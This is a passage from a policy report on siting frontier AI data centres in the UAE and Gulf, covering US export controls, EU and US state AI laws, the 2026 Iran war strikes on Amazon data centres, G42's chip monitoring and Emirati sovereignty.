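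Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Its legality is doubtful. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

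The government could argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which is difficult but possible. Yet BIS does not count showing a foreigner the running version as this kind of export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar case against the order. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

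A developer that moved a model abroad would weaken its defence against export controls. To run Fable from Abu Dhabi, Anthropic would have to send the weights there, and Rozenshtein considers weights the part of an AI model that export law fits best. BIS no longer enforces the Diffusion Rule, which had put some weights on the control list. But it can still require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without public consultation, as it did in June. A company that trained the model in Abu Dhabi could argue that its weights were foreign-made. That argument might fail if the model depended on code and designs that the company had brought from America.

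Other developers have noticed what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need approval in practice, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government has a voluntary framework for releasing frontier models but has not published it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The answers would matter to a host country that hopes for early access to the models on its territory.

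A model is much harder to control once its developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A letter like Anthropic's could not stop Abu Dhabi's K2 Think, which its developers built on an open model, but Washington could still restrict the chips it runs on.

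### Selling in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell there, wherever they are based. Article 2 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*) covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. It also covers AI systems abroad if people use their output in the EU, as when a recruiter in Abu Dhabi uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Paris.

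The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose, wherever it was trained, if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a frontier system takes about a thousand times as many calculations.

Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act's preamble says that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so looser copyright law in the host country gives little advantage to a developer that sells in France. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

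A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it. According to the text of Article 54 published by DATUREX, a representative with reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified parts of the Act and postponed others. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will not apply until August 2028. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable.

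The European Commission could not enforce the EU AI Act's rules for model providers until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that it can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, well above the UAE's whole advantage on a 100-megawatt site. The Commission cannot send inspectors into a building in Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent, but it can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market.

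A developer can avoid the Act by giving up European customers, but the UAE, with about 11 million people, cannot replace a market of 450 million. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so a developer could train an experimental model in Abu Dhabi without any duty to the EU. That exemption gives the UAE no advantage over Texas, where the developer could do the same.

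### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also assess the risks of models they use only internally.

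SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the amount of compute it uses, not by where the computers are. California can enforce the law against companies with offices or enough business in the state, including most leading American developers. Fines are small, at most $1 million per violation, so the law probably works mainly through its disclosure requirements.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so offering a model to New Yorkers is enough to bring it under the Act.

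The US federal government is more likely than Abu Dhabi to free a developer from these state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the challenges succeed, a developer that trains in Texas will benefit as much as one that trains in the Gulf.

### Trained in Abu Dhabi, sold in Paris and San Francisco

Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and sells access to it in Paris and San Francisco. The table compares the rules the developer would face if it trained the model in Texas with those it would face if it did so in Abu Dhabi.

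| Rules | Training in Texas | Training in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| US chip exports | No export licence | Licence needed unless every recipient is on the approved list |
| US warrants for user data | Apply | Apply, and may conflict with Emirati law |
| US controls on the model | Doubtful if foreigners only use it remotely | Clearer if the company sends weights to or from the UAE |
| EU AI Act | Applies | Applies in the same way |
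| EU data protection law | Applies to French users' data | Applies, with safeguards for any data sent to the UAE |
| California's SB 53 | Applies | Applies in the same way |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Applies if the model is available there | Applies in the same way |
| Planning and environmental permits | Texan and US federal | Emirati |
| Pay, hours and workplace safety on site | Mostly US federal | Emirati |
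| Tax on the site's profits | American | Emirati, and possibly American too |

Using a data centre in Abu Dhabi does not reduce the developer's obligations under any of the laws on advanced AI, and it brings stricter American controls on chips and weights. If the developer sends French users' conversations there, it will also need safeguards such as standard contract clauses, unless the European Commission has judged Emirati data protection adequate. It could instead train the model in Abu Dhabi and answer French users from a data centre in Europe, but European planning and energy rules would apply there.

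### What location does change

The developer saves the most on planning and environmental law. In Abu Dhabi it doesn't need an American air-quality permit for its gas turbines, and neighbours in Texas can't sue to stop construction. This saves little time compared with building in Texas, where permits can come quickly, but more compared with building in Germany or California.

Some environmental duties apply to the model, so they still hold when a company trains it abroad. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document the energy they used for training, or an estimate of it, even if they trained the model in the Gulf. A separate EU duty to report a data centre's energy use applies only to sites in the EU.

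Employment law mostly depends on where the site is. American rules on minimum pay, overtime and workplace safety do not apply in Abu Dhabi, though American discrimination law still protects American citizens who work there for American companies, unless complying would break local law. The difference between American and local rules matters most during construction, when the site employs the most people. Emirati law also imposes duties such as hiring quotas for citizens and limits on online speech.

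A developer with no customers in Europe or America would gain the most legal freedom. For example, an Emirati company that trained a model for Emirati ministries would avoid the EU's AI Act and probably the American state laws, but it would still need the US government's permission for the chips.

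## What did the Iran war do to the Gulf's offer?

Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe places to do business. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. By 2 March the attacks had damaged three Amazon data centres. In the Carnegie model, a six-month construction delay would eliminate the UAE's lead over the United States. But the war also made the UAE more useful to Washington, and Washington gave it easier access to chips that summer.

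### Three Amazon data centres

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with several "availability zones". Each zone is a group of data centres far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. The UAE region has three zones, and a customer whose systems run in two of them can normally keep operating if one fails.

At about 4.30pm local time on 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire", according to a company status update quoted by 404 Media. The fire department cut the power. A day later Amazon confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Water from the firefighting caused further damage. The Stack reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working and that the bank blamed a regional IT disruption,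 without naming Amazon.

Amazon's recovery forecasts soon worsened. On 2 March its engineers expected recovery to take "many hours", and a few hours later they expected it to take at least a day, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the company's Bahrain updates. In April Amazon suspended billing in both regions and said repairs would take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones.

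Bahrain fared worse because it lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported renewed disruption from drones on 24 March, and Amazon dates the loss of the second zone to April. In a September notice, copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Spreading data across zones protects against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several zones. In a country as small as Bahrain, putting the buildings further apart would not help much.

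In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a further strike, saying that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify this, although Just Security treats the hit as established. Amazon's September notice mentions only the damage in March and April. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for about three months, so any hit in July can have interrupted very little service.

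Both regions still showed a major outage in November, more than eight months after the first strike. Most customers had moved by then, using backups or whatever data they could still reach. Amazon had suggested regions in the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific, "as appropriate" for each customer's data residency requirements. A Gulf bank or ministry that has to keep its data at home would find that advice hard to follow, yet a copy abroad is the most likely to survive a war. The losses also make the Gulf's data embassies harder to sell, because foreign governments now have to consider whether Abu Dhabi is safer than their own capitals.

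Latitude Media points out that the March strikes affected only three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centres, which is a fair caution against assuming the whole region was badly damaged. But the three belonged to the world's largest cloud company, and the number of buildings is a poor measure of how many banks and shops depended on them.

### A campus in several places

In April, Iran's armed forces also released a video naming the UAE's largest project, Stargate UAE, as a potential target. The video included a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

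Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the five-gigawatt campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres around the country instead of one ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would probably be in the northern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah. The redesign also includes jamming equipment and drone and missile interceptors. It will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling too.

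The first phase is expected to continue at the original site, with some added protection from air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. This is consistent with the other sources, since most of the changes they described concern later phases. By December G42's Khazna was mobilising for the next phase, according to Telecompaper. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, or how it would affect costs and timetables.

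Splitting up the campus would remove some of its appeal. A single gigawatt-scale campus suits large training runs and can share power plants, substations and security. Several smaller sites would suit inference better. Because the UAE's government is centralised, officials who can approve one site quickly could probably approve six, but each site would need its own grid connection and air defences.

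### What the war does to a lead of two months

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main ranking, in which a UAE site is worth 3.5% more than an American one. They then modelled a short war and a long one.

| Assumption or result | Peacetime | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time to power in the UAE | 22 months | 28 months | 34 months |
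| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing hardware | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of a UAE site compared with an American one | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE drops from first to sixth of the ten countries, and opening a data centre there takes as long as in the United Kingdom. The researchers stress that these results are highly uncertain because there is little good data on the war's effects.

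Delay accounts for much of the loss. The short war lowers the value of a 100-megawatt site by about 5% of an American site's value, or some $520 million. In the American version of the model, a six-month delay costs $353 million, which is about two-thirds of that and as much as the UAE's peacetime lead. In the long war, delay accounts for about half of the loss. Construction costs and insurance matter more than the study's emphasis on speed might suggest. In the study's calculations, an eighteen-month delay, apparently with nothing else changed, would put the UAE fourth, which is a better result than a twelve-month delay combined with the higher costs.

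A strategy based on speed is therefore fragile when the lead is only two months. The war can delay shipments of equipment such as transformers, and governments cannot prevent those delays, even if they issue permits within a week. It has disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which many construction materials arrive, and the United States and Iran are still fighting for control of the Strait of Hormuz.

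Stargate UAE, where Khazna is already testing the first buildings, has so far progressed better than in the long-war scenario. But work there began in 2025, before the war. A company choosing a site now would have to order equipment, hire engineers and buy insurance in wartime, so the scenarios are more relevant to new campuses than to Stargate UAE.

### Insurers and engineers

Many ordinary commercial policies exclude damage from armed conflict, so the owner of a Gulf data centre needs separate war insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of this insurance rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Insurers also lowered the maximum they would cover.

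That price is 5% of the insured value, far above the premiums assumed in the Carnegie scenarios, which are 0.5% for a short war and 1% for a long one. The pre-war price works out at about 0.26%, so the scenarios assume only about a doubling in a short war and a quadrupling in a long one. If the quoted price is for a year, fully insuring a 100-megawatt site that costs $3.8 billion would cost $190 million annually, and two years of premiums would use up the UAE's whole peacetime advantage.

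The lower figures could still be reasonable if prices fall after the initial panic, or if owners insure only part of a site. Amazon or Microsoft could bear much of the risk itself, but a smaller developer that borrows to build would find this harder because its lenders will probably insist on cover. A Gulf government could also promise to pay for war damage, which would be a good use of its wealth, but it would owe its tenants the most when a war was cutting its income.

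Skilled workers may be as hard to secure as insurance. Some developers in the Middle East have relaxed in-person work rules because of the danger, and one workforce analyst expects salaries to include hazard pay. The UAE is especially exposed because it relies so heavily on foreign workers. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of its AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia and over 90% in Israel. Israel has struggled to keep technology workers during its own recent wars, even with its largely local workforce. The estimate doesn't cover the electrical engineers and construction managers needed to build data centres, but the UAE recruits many of those abroad too.

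Investors have not pulled out of the Gulf. A week after the March strikes, Brookfield confirmed that its data centre venture in Qatar would go ahead. Amazon says that it is replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE and remains committed to Bahrain "in the long term", though it promises no further news there until early 2027. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, acknowledged that the region now carries a "risk premium". It is hard to know how much investment the war has deterred, partly because interest in the most advanced projects may already have been declining. Just Security notes that, before the fighting started, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using AI over training new models.

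### Does hosting American data centres bring American protection?

When Gulf data-centre deals multiplied in 2025, some observers thought the host states were using them to gain security. They reasoned that the United States, which had defended the region partly for its oil, might keep defending it for its data centres once oil mattered less.

The war has given this idea little support. American data centres did not deter Iran from attacking, and American forces did not stop the drones that hit them. When the United States resumed its strikes in July, its military said it was protecting commercial shipping, the older reason for American involvement in the Gulf. Just Security concludes that the AI deals did not bind the United States to the Gulf's defence, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are coping with the consequences of a war Washington chose to start.

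This was an early test, however. Amazon's damaged sites were ordinary cloud facilities that predated the 2025 deals, and Stargate UAE had no working chips. Washington might do more to protect a campus that held a large share of OpenAI's compute. Nobody knows how many more attacks Iran would have made if American companies had not been there. But Gulf governments do not seem to be relying on data centres for their safety. Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact with each other in early December, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).

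### Does it make the host a target?

Iran has treated American technology companies as targets. The Revolutionary Guards attacked Amazon and threatened Stargate UAE, and in April they also threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the Carnegie researchers, called the March strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and expects such attacks to spread beyond the Middle East as AI becomes more important (quoted in Kahn, 2026).

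The UAE and Bahrain would probably have been attacked anyway, because both host American bases. On the same day in July that Iran made its claim about Amazon, it also claimed strikes on American military sites in Jordan, which has no part in the Gulf's AI boom, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*. In December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated that Iran aims at American bases and not at its neighbours, adding that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand". That is hard to reconcile with the Guards' boast that they destroyed an Amazon site with several missiles.

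Data centres seem to have changed what Iran attacks within a host country more than which countries it attacks. By hitting one, an enemy can hurt both an American company and the local economy, and a data centre is likely to be less well defended than a military base. The danger should grow with the size of the site, and Abu Dhabi's original plan put all five gigawatts near an air base.

### More useful to Washington

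The war also raised the UAE's diplomatic value. Just Security describes the July export rule as partly a reward for a "close and vocal supporter" in the war. The UAE may also help end the war. Emirati and Qatari officials met Vice President JD Vance at the White House on 3 December to try to revive talks with Iran, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026).

Those talks are far from an agreement. Qatar and Pakistan brokered a deal in June that collapsed within weeks, and Trump ruled out any further agreement with Iran in early December. The two sides now exchange strikes less often, but the war shows no sign of ending. Fighting between Saudi Arabia and Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi rebels has also escalated, so a developer that moved its project from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh would still face danger.

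Just Security warns that the wartime export decision favouring the UAE could be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or the leadership in Washington changes. For now, chips are easier to bring into Abu Dhabi than before the war, but American companies have to decide how many to put within range of Iranian missiles.

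## What control does the host state give up?

Abu Dhabi bears the risk of an Iranian strike on its data centres, but American companies and officials decide much of what happens inside them. Whether that means the UAE has lost control depends on the kind of control.

### Who controls what at Stargate UAE

A government has legal authority over a data centre if its courts and officials can give binding orders there. The owner holds title to the land, the buildings or the chips. The operator runs the machines from day to day and decides who can log in. Suppliers provide the chips, software and AI models, and can stop providing them. At Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate, these four kinds of control are divided between the UAE and the United States.

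| Kind of control | UAE and Emirati companies | United States and American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Land, buildings, workers, electricity | Chip exports; data that American companies hold |
| Ownership | The site, and any chips G42 buys | Any chips the American companies buy |
| Operation | Probably the buildings' power and cooling | The computing itself |
| Supply | Land, electricity, much of the capital | Chips, cloud software, frontier models |

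The UAE still controls the police and the electricity supply. Sam Winter-Levy, quoted in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), said that Gulf states could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers "or even try to seize control of the chips", though they could then expect no replacements.

Legal authority is the least settled of the four. Marks asks whose law governs a model's weights if an American developer trains it in a Saudi data centre, and whether Riyadh could refuse a demand from Washington to disclose the model. Nobody knows, and Marks thinks this is partly why developers have signed few agreements to train models in Saudi Arabia.

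The UAE has shared legal authority with the United States before. The UAE Embassy points out that American customs officers inspect travellers in Abu Dhabi and enforce American law there. But those officers deal with people travelling to America, whereas the chips will stay in Abu Dhabi.

### What Washington would see

In February 2026 G42 announced it would develop a "common operating picture", a system for monitoring the American AI chips in its data centres. The next day Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* dates the hearing to 24 February. According to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026), Helberg said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance"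 that nobody was improperly using the clusters G42 owns.

G42 said the system would verify where each chip was and who physically controlled it, and continuously show whether its users were authorised. A location check would detect a rack shipped to Shanghai, but not a company in Shanghai renting a rack elsewhere over the internet. G42 therefore also plans to use cryptography to track its clusters' work down to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

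Accounts differ on who would see the results. Helberg spoke of American policymakers, and the UAE Embassy says the system gives "US partners" a real-time view. G42 promised only "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities", which could mean anything from live access in Washington to a quarterly report. If Emirati ministries use the same clusters, a foreign government would learn something about them even from a record of who ran how much work, and when. G42's announcement leaves open whether American officials could see any of the content.

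G42 has announced that it intends to let Washington monitor its data centres, and the UAE Embassy still describes a pilot, although TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* treats the monitoring as already built. G42 does have a secure computing area, the Regulated Technology Environment, with restricted access, staff screening and constant logging. After the two governments met in March, the US State Department called it "already operational" (The National, *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*, 2026). Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, has said that organisations using it will undergo regular audits (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

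Helberg stressed that the common operating picture was voluntary, but G42 could hardly refuse while it was still waiting for most of the chips it wanted. G42 has not needed a licence since July, so its main reason to keep up the monitoring is that it will want another approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in April 2027.

Other hosts may have less choice about accepting such monitoring. Helberg said that a successful trial could "scale across the Pax Silica ecosystem", according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026). Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and critical minerals, and Qatar is also a member. If Washington came to expect this monitoring everywhere, a state that refused it would look suspicious.

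### Why G42 might sell itself

The idea of selling part of G42 to Americans became public within days of the July rule. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. Within a few days in September, Bloomberg reported on two sets of exploratory talks. One was about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to the business news service AGBI, and the other was about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. According to TNW's summary, G42 might instead set up a new entity in the United States. The company had made no final decision and would not comment on confidential discussions. By early December it did not appear to have announced a sale or a new entity.

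The pressure to sell arises because G42's permission lasts for less time than a data centre takes to build. Carnegie researchers estimate that a project in the UAE takes 22 months in peacetime. A building approved in July 2026, when the rule came out, would open around May 2028, more than a year after the permission lapses. G42 could buy chips early and store them, but they would lose value, and it cannot stockpile chips that Nvidia has not yet released. Anyone asked to finance or rent the building will want to know what happens if BIS does not renew the permission. The eight American companies on the same list do not have this problem, because their permissions have no end date.

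American ownership would free G42 from a known deadline but leave it more exposed to other decisions by the US government. BIS can remove an American company from the list too, President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build abroad, and in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. TNW's argument that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right" is therefore too strong. G42 could instead keep its present owners and apply for a new approval, as the Federal Register notice allows, but that approval might also have an end date.

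How much control the UAE would lose in a sale depends on which businesses G42 included. G42 owns most of Khazna, which has over 70% of the national data centre market, according to Arab News. Its subsidiary Core42 has a $3.54 billion agreement with Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi government to develop a "sovereign cloud" for public services. If G42 sold a majority of the group, American shareholders would control most of the country's data centre business and a company that helps run government computer systems. The UAE would give up much less by moving only the restricted chips into an American entity, but BIS has not said whether that would be enough.

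### Losing service, and leaking secrets

Even if the ownership of G42 never changes, the UAE depends on services that others can withdraw. Winter-Levy notes that the United States could revoke or limit chip licences. The harm from that would build slowly because installed chips would keep working, whereas losing access to a model causes immediate disruption, as Anthropic's customers in Abu Dhabi discovered in June. Such interruptions will do more damage as the government relies more on AI, and Abu Dhabi aims to have the world's first "fully AI-native" government by 2027.

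G42 has looked for ways to reduce this risk. In September 2025 it wanted to add chip suppliers besides Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). But the other chipmakers it named as partners two months later, AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, are also American, so they would have to obey the same export rules. They could still help if Nvidia ran short of chips or raised its prices.

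Open models offer better protection, since G42 could keep using them after a dispute. In July 2026 the company joined an alliance that Nvidia started to promote them. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

A host can also give away information by using a foreign company's AI. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* gives the example of a national oil company that uses such a service to plan its trading. Its questions would reveal how much oil it expects to produce and how it is hedging against price changes. A ministry that asks for help with scenarios reveals which emergencies it is preparing for. If the AI company is American, American investigators could demand its log of these questions, just as they can demand its other data.

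Rules that keep data in the country do not address this risk, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds that no Gulf state has publicly identified it. France has addressed it for its armed forces by requiring the French developer Mistral to run all of the forces' AI on infrastructure that France controls. Abu Dhabi could do something similar by running an open model on chips that G42 owns and operates. The model would usually be some months behind the best, and Abu Dhabi would also need to ensure that the common operating picture did not pass the same information to Washington.

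### Less room to deal with China

In January 2025 the chief executive of M42, an Abu Dhabi health-care AI company, said it was "completely agnostic" between American and Chinese technology, but Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s M42 Agnostic on Tech, Focused on Deeper US Ties* (2025) notes that M42 planned to move closer to the United States. The UAE's official line is now much firmer. Ambassador Al Otaiba says on the embassy's website that the country is "not hedging" and "not diversifying away."

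By then, G42 had spent more than a year cutting its ties with China. According to Fortune (2023), it began to phase out purchases from Huawei in 2023, before Microsoft invested. Microsoft's investment reportedly added limits on whom G42 could deal with. G42 may not use Microsoft's AI chips for surveillance, and must ask before sharing the technology with foreign governments or armed forces.

American influence seems to extend beyond these written terms. Helberg told Congress that when the United States raised concerns about "various transactions involving China", the UAE had "worked to address those concerns". This suggests that Emirati officials now consider Washington's reaction before they approve a Chinese deal, though that falls short of a veto.

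The ambassador nevertheless overstates how completely the UAE has committed itself. An Abu Dhabi university built K2 Think on a Chinese open model, and MGX has invested in Mistral as well as in American developers. Washington has tolerated these hedges in models and investment, but they would not help the UAE replace its American chips. Chinese models can also create a new dependence. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* warns that switching models is expensive once a ministry has built services around one or trained it on local data.

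### Power, water and other people's wars

Running the five-gigawatt campus at full power all year would take about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than the output of the four reactors at Barakah, the nuclear plant that supplies roughly a quarter of the UAE's power. Because the state owns the utilities, it could legally divert electricity from the campus to homes during a hot summer. But that would break the promise of reliable power it had used to attract tenants.

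Cooling adds to these demands. Khazna says that for every unit of power its computers use, its sites use about half a unit more for cooling and other needs. It puts the regional average at 0.8 units, while Singapore allows new sites no more than 0.3. Khazna uses mainly recycled water and is investing in liquid cooling, which should reduce the extra power its sites need. Marks expects data centres on this scale in Saudi Arabia to require new power stations and new desalination plants to supply cooling water.

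A host state also has less say over what the users of its data centres do. G42 promises foreign governments "full legal authority" over their data and systems in its digital embassies. The UAE gives up little control this way as long as no government has publicly signed up. But a state may suffer for the work done in its data centres even if it cannot inspect that work. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the US military used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments during the strikes on Iran, and Iran said it had attacked cloud facilities for "their role in supporting military operations".

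### Dependence as a choice

Emirati officials reject the idea that they have given up sovereignty. "We made a choice," says Al Otaiba, "and we are doubling down on it." At the March meeting in Washington, the Emirati side said it wanted to move closer to American technology and standards while "preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". This position has a serious argument behind it, since states often bind themselves by treaty in return for things they want more, and being able to do so is part of being sovereign.

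The UAE has accepted limits on its control before. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, which its embassy presents as part of the country's "track record of trust", the UAE committed not to enrich uranium at home. It then built the reactors that now provide some of the spare power it can offer to AI companies.

The UAE stands to gain a great deal of compute. Under the May 2025 framework, G42 was to receive up to 100,000 advanced chips a year, far more than China could have sold it. Local engineers gain experience with the newest hardware, and the state earns rent from tenants. Emirati customers also get access to American frontier models, though the US government can end that access.

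The UAE has gained influence in Washington too. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, attended the March meeting and said that Congress "highly valued" the partnership. The sovereign fund Mubadala is a founding member of a new Pax Silica investor group, together with Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counts at least ten actions by the Trump administration that benefited the UAE. The report is partisan and presents these actions as the result of corruption, but the list also suggests that the UAE can win favourable decisions in Washington.

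The best argument for the UAE's choice is that full independence was never available. Winter-Levy thinks the Gulf states could develop AI capabilities of their own but would still need foreign chips "for the foreseeable future". If the UAE had refused the American conditions, it would have had fewer and weaker chips and would probably have depended on China instead.

That is a good defence of the UAE's decision to side with the United States, but a weaker one of each further concession, because the UAE's choice is free only while it can change its mind. A reactor runs for decades on fuel that several countries sell, whereas AI chips need replacing within a few years and nearly all the good ones require US permission. If relations with Washington broke down, the UAE could buy Huawei equipment again, but it could not easily buy back G42.

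### Landlord or third power?

Gulf leaders want the region to become a third AI power alongside the United States and China. Marks argues that Saudi Arabia is instead becoming a landlord to foreign AI companies.

Renting out data centres brings in a lot of money, but it is only part of the industry. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that the building, electricity and upkeep make up a little under a third of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site. A landlord charging just enough rent to cover these costs would collect about $13.5 billion a year from a full five-gigawatt campus, most of which would pay for the buildings.

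Marks thinks a state that hosts foreign technology companies can use the income to develop technology of its own. Singapore spent thirty years investing in universities, skilled workers and local chip designers, and built a semiconductor industry. Ireland has hosted large American data centres for decades but still has little technology of its own. Saudi Arabia has the money to follow Singapore, but the way it divides its spending between infrastructure and research suggests to Marks that it will remain only a host for now.

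The UAE has gone further. It owns stakes in several leading developers, and G42 runs clusters and sells AI services. In October 2026, Xiao said the country could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). G42 has already agreed to deploy an AI supercomputer in India (Ghosh, 2026, *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*), but the machine will use Cerebras chips, so this Emirati export also depends on an American supplier.

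The region's own models do not yet make it a third power. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon models from scratch, but it used Amazon's cloud for the early versions. Qatar's Fanar project concentrates on Arabic. Adapting open models, as K2 Think's developers did, makes sensible use of limited compute but leaves the Gulf dependent on what foreign developers choose to release.

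Local companies also control much less of the computing than of the buildings. Khazna dominates the market for data centre buildings in the UAE, but the May 2025 framework gave American companies four-fifths of the new chips. American companies also received the first licences, which Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* called a setback to the UAE's ambition to own and export AI products.

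G42's share is small for a company that wants to compete with the leading developers. Even at 100,000 chips a year, it would have to save up at least two years' supply and use it all to train a single frontier model. It can import more without a licence until April 2027, if it can find the chips and the power. If it has to become an American company to continue after that, Americans will own most of the company that gives the UAE its best chance of becoming a third AI power.

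## Does competition among host states weaken the governance of frontier AI?

Host states' deals can harm people who have no part in them. If somebody uses a model trained in Abu Dhabi to attack a hospital in Manila, neither the UAE nor the developer pays for most of the damage. Critics therefore fear that states competing for data centres will drop safety rules that the rest of the world depends on. So far, the Gulf states' competition has loosened American supervision of chips more than it has loosened safety rules, few of which host states control.

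### How a race to the bottom would work

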